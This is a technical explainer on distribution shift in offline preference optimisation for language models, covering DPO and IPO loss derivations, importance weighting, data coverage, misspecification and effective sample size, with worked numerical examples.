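# Distribution shift in offline preference optimisation for large language models

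## How offline preference optimisation works and where its distributions differ

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, a chosen one that a person or an automated judge preferred and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. The methods are called "offline" because the model generates no new text during training. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

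A language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Some other model or a group of writers may have produced the responses in the data, and the distribution those responses came from is the sampling distribution. It was fixed before training began and may differ greatly from the policy. Even if the two match at first, the policy changes during training while the data stays the same. Response shift is the difference between the sampling distribution and the policy's current distribution.

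Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, trained on a version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with about 63,000 pairs whose responses came from GPT-4, Llama-2 and other models. A team that wants to improve a different model with such data has three options. It can train on the pairs as they are, which costs least; reweight them so that pairs resembling its own model's output count for more; or keep only the prompts, have its model write new responses and pay for new labels. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data can significantly affect DPO's performance. However, experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) showed that the model's own responses are not always better training material.

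### From human choices to a loss on pairs

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers to get a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect preference pairs and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to move the SFT model towards high scores. DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss.

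The derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

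Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

Next comes the goal of training, which is the same as in RLHF:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses the policy produces, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty guards against distribution shift because it keeps the policy near the distribution that the reward model's training data came from, and the reward model is accurate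 only near that distribution.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, derives it by moving the penalty inside the average. Apart from a constant, the objective then equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted version of the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is the reweighted reference model itself:

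$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that normalises the probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 0.5 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^5$, or about 148.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text. But it can be turned around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

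$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model and the awkward term cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt and share the same $Z(x)$. What remains is a preference probability that contains only the optimal policy and the reference model. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. With $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response, the loss is

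$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The RLHF objective averages over responses from the policy, whereas the DPO loss averages over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* attributes the practical difference between the two methods to the last substitution in the derivation, where $\pi_\theta$ replaces $\pi^*$. $\pi^*$ has a definite form for every response, but $\pi_\theta$ only has to fit the pairs in the data.

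### One pair in numbers

Lambert shows that the loss takes four lines of code. The code subtracts the policy's log-probability of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, does the same for the reference model, and subtracts the reference model's result from the policy's. It then multiplies this difference by $\beta$ and applies $-\log\sigma$.

At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so the difference is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 3. The gap between them has widened by 5, so the margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is now about 0.474.

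The chosen response is now 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one is one-twentieth as likely, yet the loss has fallen by less than a third. The pair also still influences training, because its gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, has fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.38.

The loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the chosen response had instead fallen by 1 relative to the reference model, and that of the rejected response by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.474. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes explicit that DPO compares policy-to-reference ratios rather than raw probabilities, so a response can be the less probable of the two and still count as the preferred one.

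A close relative of DPO treats the margin differently. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worried about pairs in which one response always wins. The Bradley-Terry model can match such a preference only with an infinite difference in reward, and DPO then drives the rejected response towards zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target for the gap. In one line, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$:

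$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right].$$

For $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5. The pair in the example has a gap of 5, so its loss and gradient under IPO are zero, while DPO would keep widening the gap.

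### Four distributions over responses

The derivation involves four distributions, and much confusion comes from treating two of them as one. The sampling distribution, $\mu$, produced the responses in the preference pairs. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the fixed model that the loss compares the policy against. The current policy, $\pi_\theta$, starts as a copy of the reference model and changes with every update. The optimal policy, $\pi^*$, would maximise the regularised objective under people's true rewards, but nobody can observe it. Which of these distributions coincide depends on where the responses came from and how far training has gone.

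| Who wrote the responses | At the first update | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_\theta$; only $\pi^*$ differs | $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$; $\pi_\theta$ has left both, towards $\pi^*$ if training goes well |
| Another model | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_\theta$; $\mu$ and $\pi^*$ each differ | In general no two coincide |
| The policy itself, anew at every update | $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_\theta$ | $\mu = \pi_\theta$; both have left $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |

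The three-way match in the top row is brief. In RLHF, the SFT model writes the responses that train the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the policy typically equals that SFT model only at the first update and drifts further from it afterwards. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy drifts away from the training data in the same way.

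Rafailov and colleagues covered several of these cases in the original DPO experiments. For film reviews, the pairs came from their own fine-tuned model. For summaries of Reddit posts, the human preferences compared texts from a different SFT model with similar training. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations with responses from an unknown large model. To bring $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ closer to $\mu$, they first fine-tuned their model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model, though this approximates only the chosen half of $\mu$. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on both chosen and rejected responses, which approximates the whole sampling distribution.

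In some datasets, the chosen and rejected responses come from different distributions. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) pairs a chosen gold answer from an outside source with a rejected sample from the reference model. The rejected response therefore matches the policy's distribution at the start of training, while the chosen one may be very unlikely under it.

The DPO loss contains no term for $\mu$, so the sampling distribution affects training only through which pairs are in the dataset and how often each occurs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage because it lets developers use responses from any source. Developers lose nothing by this in the ideal case where some setting of the model's parameters reproduces every preference probability exactly. That setting is the best one for each pair separately,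 so it stays the best however often each pair occurs. Under misspecification, when no such setting exists, training fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones, and the pairs that are common in the data may be rare among the policy's current outputs.

### Prompts, responses and preferences

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes preference data with three distributions: prompts, responses to a given prompt, and preferences between two given responses. Each can shift between the data and the model's later use while the others stay fixed.

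*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) includes controlled examples of a change in prompts and a change in responses. In the prompt example, the training data were summaries of Reddit posts and the test data were summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers for both. The response example kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after repeated rounds of DPO. In a change in preferences, the prompts and responses stay the same but the judgements differ, as when crowd workers label the pairs but the finished model's users are clinicians who would have chosen differently.

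Response shift and changes in people's preferences call for different remedies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens response shift to covariate shift, in which the inputs to a prediction change but the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. Under response shift, the old labels remain correct but concern texts that the policy now seldom writes. Giving some pairs more weight might conceivably repair this. If people's preferences have changed, the labels are out of date, and weights computed from response probabilities cannot correct them.

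### Importance weights and coverage

The classical tool for covariate shift is the importance weight: the probability of a sample under the distribution one cares about, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. An average over old data with these weights equals, in expectation, an average over new data. For a preference pair, Ackermann and colleagues show that the probability of the prompt and the probability of the label appear above and below the line and cancel, which leaves a product of two ratios:

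$$w(x,y_c,y_r) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\mu(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\mu(y_r\mid x)}.$$

If the reference model generated the pair in the numerical example, the pair's weight is now $e^{2}\cdot e^{-3} = e^{-1}$, so the policy would produce these two responses together about 0.37 times as often as the reference model did.

The formula requires the sampler's probabilities, which are unavailable for the dialogue data because its author is unidentified. The weights also vary greatly. The probability of a long text is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so modest differences per token multiply into enormous ratios, and a few pairs can dominate the average. Ackermann and colleagues describe one standard compromise, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

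Weights can only change how much each response already in the data counts. Coverage describes whether the data contains the right responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. If this value is at most a constant $C$, the policy $\pi$ produces no response more than $C$ times as often as the sampler $\mu$ does. Global coverage means that one such bound holds for every possible policy. Local coverage is a weaker condition that requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

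A language model gives every text some positive probability, so the ratio is always finite when a language model wrote the data. But a kind of answer that the sampler gives once in a billion tries will almost certainly be missing from 63,000 pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show the effect of such a gap in an example with three responses. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, but the sampler produces only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and does not constrain the third. A policy that gives the third response a probability of 1% can have exactly the same loss as one that gives it 98%, and reweighting cannot separate them because no pair contains that response.

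### How often new responses arrive

The remaining option is to generate fresh data. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the choices by $s$, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the generating model. Offline training has $s = \infty$ because all responses exist before the first update. Online training has $s = 1$, so every batch comes from the latest version of the policy. Semi-online training lies in between, and their experiments used values of 5, 10 and 100. A larger $s$ makes training more efficient, since many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update.

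Fresh responses also need fresh labels, which people cannot supply fast enough. Lanchantin and colleagues instead used a reward model to rank answers to everyday requests and a program to check final answers in mathematics. The loss can stay the same. Tang and colleagues used the same IPO formula for online and offline training, changing only the source of the responses. Both groups found that online training generally did better than offline training.

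Responses drawn from the policy being trained are on-policy data, and all others are off-policy, including those from an older copy of the same model. By this definition, semi-online training is slightly off-policy most of the time. Some researchers use the terms more loosely. In *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a response counts as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, so text from another source can also qualify.

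### Measuring distance and success

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is its KL divergence from the reference model. Song and colleagues stress that the direction of the divergence matters. The divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over the policy's responses, so estimating it requires fresh samples from the policy. The divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, requires only samples from the reference model. Tang and colleagues estimated the policy's divergence from the SFT model using one response to each of 256 prompts, and treated it as a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. In their runs, quality rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The fall is over-optimisation, in which the trained objective still improves while true quality declines.

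Distance from the reference model is a measure of response shift only if the reference model wrote the data. With UltraFeedback, a policy can sit right on top of its reference model and still be far from GPT-4's answers. A more direct check is how probable the policy finds the responses in the dataset. Whole-text probabilities are too small to compare (200 tokens at 0.5 each give about $6 \times 10^{-61}$), so Zhou and colleagues use an average per token:

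$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. This needs no knowledge of who wrote the text. It has a flaw, though. When Zhou and colleagues sampled responses from an SFT model and scored them with that same model, the values varied widely, because a model is more certain of its wording on some prompts than on others. A low value can therefore mean a foreign text or merely an open-ended question. Comparing each token's probability with what a random draw from the model would receive at that position removes part of the ambiguity.

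Changes in the policy's average log-probability on held-out responses from the sampling distribution are easier to interpret than its absolute level. That distribution is fixed in offline training, so when the average falls, the KL divergence from the data to the policy has grown by about the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends tracking the log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses during training, alongside the divergence from the reference model.

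Researchers mostly measure success by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed comparison response. Rafailov and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge, reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. In a check on those summaries, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 67% of comparisons and two human raters agreed with each other on 65%, so GPT-4 was about as dependable as a second person. But when Lanchantin and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4 assess the same offline DPO model on the same benchmark, its win rate was 53.2% with one and 38.3% with the other. Win rates are comparable only if the judge, the prompts and the comparison responses are the same.

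## When statistical theory calls for reweighting

DPO is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation, and statisticians have long studied how such estimates behave when the training data and the cases the model is later used on follow different distributions. They found that the effect depends on whether the model can represent the true distribution of outcomes, which for DPO are the preference labels. Importance weights mostly add noise if it can, but otherwise the source of the responses affects the result however much data a team collects.

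### When the sampling distribution drops out

Let $p^*$ be the true probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the policy implies through the DPO formula. For a single prompt and unlimited data, the average loss is

$$L_\mu(\theta) = \sum_{y_1,\,y_2} \mu(y_1)\,\mu(y_2)\,\Big[H(p^*) + d\big(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta\big)\Big].$$

$H(p^*)$, the entropy of the label, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because it comes from people's own inconsistency. The second term, $d$, is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $p^*$ and $p_\theta$.

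Suppose some setting $\theta_0$ reproduces every preference. Then $d$, which cannot be negative, is zero for every pair, so no other setting can do better, whatever the multipliers $\mu(y_1)\mu(y_2)$ are. Importance weights would replace these multipliers with other positive ones, which would not move the minimum. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) proves this for maximum likelihood in general and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the same fact geometrically. DPO projects the true reward function onto the set of reward functions that the policy can express, with weights set by the number of pairs of each kind. If the true reward function is in that set, it projects onto itself whatever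 the weights.

The proof uses each assumption at a different step. Because the model can represent the preferences, all the divergences can be zero at once. Coverage makes the minimum unique, because a missing response has a multiplier of zero, which allows ties like the one in the earlier IPO example. Unlimited data lets the proof use the true probability $p^*$ in place of the observed labels. In a real dataset most pairs have a single label, so the observed frequency is 0 or 1 even if $p^*$ is 0.7. The proof also assumes that training reaches the minimum and that people judge a text the same way whoever wrote it.

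With limited data the sampling distribution does matter, though this is still no reason for weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models that can represent the truth, among them logistic regression, whose loss has the same form as DPO's. Above a certain sample size, the extra loss of the plain, unweighted estimate on the target distribution is at most proportional to

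$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $n$ is the number of samples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target distributions, which measure how sharply data from each would pin down the parameters. They also proved that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The result needs no limit on the ratio between the two distributions.

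For example, suppose there are two kinds of pair, each governed by its own parameter. One kind makes up 99% of the data and the other 1%, but each makes up half of the later cases. The trace is $0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01 \approx 50.5$, compared with 2 when there is no shift, so the team needs about 25 times as many pairs for the same accuracy. Collecting more pairs of the rare kind would help, but weighting would not, because it would multiply every pair that depends on the rare kind's parameter by the same factor.

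The argument applies to DPO's loss, not to offline methods in general. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, start from the exact solution for IPO, the variant with a finite target for the gap. There, the log-ratio gap between two responses equals $1/\tau$ times the difference in how often each would beat a response from the sampler. The optimal policy therefore depends on the sampler. For example, with three responses A, B and C that have true rewards 0, 2 and 1, a uniform reference model and $\tau = 0.1$, IPO makes B 7.7 times as probable as C if the sampler generates all three equally often, but only 4.8 times if it generates A 90% of the time. The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly in both cases, and DPO with a fully flexible policy would give the same result under either sampler.

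### When the model cannot match every preference

Shimodaira considered both well-specified and misspecified models. According to Ge and colleagues' summary, when the model is well specified and the sample is very large, no weighted estimate beats the unweighted one. When the model is misspecified, the unweighted estimate converges to the wrong target, because it minimises the average loss over the training inputs rather than the later ones. Importance weights correct this by making the average reflect the later inputs. In the usual illustration, a straight line fitted to a curve cannot match it everywhere, and the weights determine where the errors fall. Ge and colleagues add that the weighted estimate is optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, provided that the density ratio has an upper limit.

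DPO can be misspecified in two ways, the first of which comes from the annotators' preferences. Chen and colleagues proved that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampler only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, even when the policy is completely flexible. Their proof concentrates the sampler on two responses, which forces the fit to match the preference between them. If the optimum is the same for every sampler, it must match the preference between every pair of responses, so a single set of rewards explains all the preferences. Pooling annotators with different tastes usually violates this condition, because an average of several Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model.

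The second route is through the network, which may be unable to express the right policy even when the preferences are well behaved. Ge and colleagues suggest that language models have so many parameters that the well-specified case is a fair approximation. Gopalan and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a language model still has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so its reward functions form a low-dimensional surface in a much larger space. Neither count settles the matter for a particular training run. A large network can fit almost any finite set of pairs, but the consistency proof needs one parameter setting that is right for every response, including those outside the dataset. Fine-tuning also stays close to the starting model, so it reaches a narrower range of policies than the architecture allows.

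### Three responses and one parameter

The responses A, B and C are enough to show the effect. Give them a feature with values 0, 1 and 2, which might stand for length. Their true rewards remain 0, 2 and 1, so people like the medium answer best. The reference model is uniform, $\beta = 1$, and the policy has one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \exp\big(\theta f(y)\big).$$

A positive $\theta$ favours long answers and a negative one short answers. No value makes B the most probable, so the model is misspecified.

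DPO's implicit reward for this policy is $\theta f(y)$, up to a constant. From A to B, the reward rises by 2 as the feature rises by 1, so pairs of A and B give $\theta = 2$. From B to C, the reward falls by 1 as the feature rises by 1, so $\theta = -1$. From A to C, the reward rises by 1 as the feature rises by 2, so $\theta = 0.5$. Each value reproduces the preference for its own pair exactly, but a dataset with all three kinds of pair requires a compromise.

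The regularised objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, has its own best value. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(f, r)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(f)},$$

which is the slope of a least-squares line through the rewards, with each response counted as often as the policy itself produces it. The only solution is $\theta \approx 0.33$, where the objective is 1.055. The untrained reference model scores 1.

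| Pairs in the data | Fitted $\theta$ | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2 | 0.44 |
| B and C only | −1 | 0.31 |
| A and C only | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| All three kinds equally often | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 80% A and B, 10% each of the others | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| 80% B and C, 10% each of the others | −0.31 | 0.85 |

In every row, the data are unlimited and the labels are correct. Only the mix of pairs changes, and it determines whether the trained model is better or worse than the reference model. The equal mix is what the reference model would produce if it wrote the responses itself, so the data match the policy perfectly at the first update. Even with this mix, the fit misses the peak slightly.

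Gopalan and colleagues construct a harsher case, also with three responses and one parameter. The rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and the policy is proportional to $(e^{\theta}, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. If most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. The average reward then falls below that of the uniform starting policy. If most pairs compare the first two responses, DPO ranks those two correctly. Their formal analysis holds for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to its starting point. The sampler covers all three responses well, so missing coverage does not cause the failure.

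### The weight that corrects a pair

Ackermann and colleagues applied this reasoning to a policy that moves. They consider a separate reward model, fitted to pairs from the starting policy and then used to train later versions. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward parameters with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's pairs, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi$. By definition,

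$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge L_\pi(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are equal at the first update, when the policies are the same. After that, a misspecified reward model generally does worse with $\theta^\circ$, and more data from the starting policy only bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it does not converge to the intended value even with unlimited data.

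In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so the same parameters define both the reward estimate and the distribution on which it should be accurate. The argument still applies, but every update changes the target distribution for the next one.

The remedy is the pair weight introduced earlier. Written out in full, the average loss $\ell$ over new pairs from the current policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{P(x)\,\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\,p^*(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)}{P(x)\,\mu(y_c\mid x)\,\mu(y_r\mid x)\,p^*(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)}\;\ell\right].$$

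The prompt probability $P(x)$ and the label probability $p^*$ cancel only if prompts and preferences have not changed. The WPO method of Zhou and colleagues uses only the policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this equals the proper correction, up to a constant, only if the sampler was uniform.

In the three-response example, a sampler that writes A once in 17 tries, and B and C eight times each, produces the mix in which 80% of pairs compare B and C. Plain DPO gives $\theta = -0.31$ on this mix. Reweighting every pair for the current policy and refitting, repeated until nothing changes, gives $\theta = 0.29$. At that point, pairs of A and B count 2.8 times, pairs of A and C 3.8 times, and pairs of B and C 0.64 times. The objective rises from 0.85 to 1.054, almost its maximum. The fit still differs slightly from 0.33 because DPO measures errors in preference probabilities,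 while the regularised objective depends on the rewards themselves. Sampling fresh pairs from the policy at every step would also give 0.29.

That calculation assumes unlimited data. For $N$ pairs, Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

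$W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one pair. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of reward models can fit random noise in $N$ samples and shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound therefore goes to zero with more data, whereas the unweighted estimate's error may not. But both terms grow in proportion to $W$, so raising the weight limit tenfold requires about a hundred times as many pairs to keep the same bound. With 63,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about $0.011\,C$ when $W = 1$ and $1.08\,C$ when $W = 100$. At $W = 100$ the bound is uninformative, since the loss cannot exceed $C$. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but weights on whole responses can far exceed 100.

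### What the weights cost

If the policy makes each token 1.05 times as likely as the sampler did, a response of 200 tokens has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,300. If both responses in a pair have this weight, the pair has a weight of about 300 million. With a ratio of 0.95 per token, a single 200-token response has a weight of about 0.000035.

The effective sample size expresses the damage as a number of equally weighted examples:

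$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full number of pairs. If 999 pairs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 17,300, the effective sample size is 1.1, even though the team paid for 1,000 labels.

Less extreme drift also greatly reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the logarithm of the per-token ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over the 400 tokens of a pair, the log-weight then has a variance of 4. If it is roughly normal, the effective share of the sample is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, which leaves about 1,150 of 63,000 pairs. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the share is one in nine million. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures only indicate the scale. Ge and colleagues cite a general result by Chatterjee and Diaconis from 2018 that the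 sample size needed for importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. The relevant divergence here is that of the pair, which is twice that of a single response.

Two standard methods limit this variance. The first is the compromise mentioned earlier, flattened weights $w^\eta$, which go back to Shimodaira. With $\eta = 0.5$ the weight of 17,300 becomes about 132, and with $\eta = 0.1$ it becomes 2.7. The target of the fit is then a distribution between the sampler's and the policy's. In the three-response example with the skewed sampler, $\eta = 0.5$ gives $\theta \approx 0.08$, between the uncorrected −0.31 and the fully weighted 0.29.

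Relative weights compare the policy with a mixture of the sampler and the policy:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary weight. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it cannot exceed 10, and the weight of 17,300 becomes 9.995. Relative weights cap $W$ and leave small weights almost unchanged, whereas flattening pulls both very large and very small weights towards 1.

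Ackermann and colleagues combined the two devices in their language-model experiments, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. That $\eta$ alone reduces a weight of 17,300 to 1.01. Their theory justifies full weights, but in practice they could reweight the data only very slightly, so any benefit in their trials is weak evidence for the consistency argument.

### Weights in heavily trained networks

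The case for weighting depends on the model being unable to fit every training example, so that the weights determine which examples it fits best. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that can fit them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested such networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each and multiplied the loss for one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the loss weights changed the share of test images labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and that share. Networks trained with different loss weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, about as often as networks with the same loss weights but different random starts, which agreed on 78%.

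Their explanation draws on a theorem about linear models. When a boundary can separate the two classes, no finite parameters minimise the logistic loss, because scaling them up always lowers it further. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. The boundary then converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends on the examples' positions and not on their weights. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect where down-weighting them had none, so discarding pairs may still work in training runs long enough for the effect of weights to fade.

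In response, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained formally why the effect of importance weights fades, using the margin and the solutions that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises their finding that, when training is finite, the benefit of the weights depends on how they affect the margin and how well they balance the source and target distributions. The effect is therefore real but temporary, and it varies with settings unrelated to the shift.

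DPO has the same logistic loss, and with one label per pair a large model can usually satisfy every label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that DPO keeps widening the gap on a one-sided preference at any $\beta$, so $\beta$ does not act like an L2 penalty here. Weights should therefore matter in a short run and lose their effect in a very long one, though how long is unclear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to converge, compared with the usual three or four. Preference training also normally stops after a few passes, which suggests that weights still have an effect when it ends. But Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes in classification tasks, so applying their results to likelihood ratios on preference pairs is an extrapolation.

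### What similar data guarantee

Data from the reference model have one clear advantage: at the first update every weight is 1, and the plain loss is exactly the loss on the policy's own output. How long this lasts depends on how far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues bound the disadvantage of the unweighted estimate by two terms, each the difference between one model's loss under the old distribution and its loss under the new. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits such differences in terms of the KL divergence. In the limit of unlimited data, it gives

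$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \le 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

At a divergence of 0.01, the excess loss is at most $0.2\,C$. At 0.25, the bound reaches $C$ and is no longer informative. Slight changes in the probabilities of a few hundred tokens can produce a divergence that large. Similarity at the start therefore gives a guarantee only for the first small steps, after which accuracy depends on how closely the model can represent the preferences. A well-specified model can learn without this guarantee, even from a very different sampler, if the data are plentiful and cover the responses that matter.

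Keeping the data close to the policy throughout training removes the mismatch but does not ensure that training converges. Chen and colleagues analysed repeated rounds of DPO in which a share $\lambda$ of the sampling distribution comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed one. Their example has three responses whose preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each response beats the next 80% of the time, the reference model stays fixed and uniform, and $\beta = 0.1$. By their formula, the balanced policy is unstable once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.14, and the probabilities then rotate from round to round. A larger $\beta$ raises the threshold.

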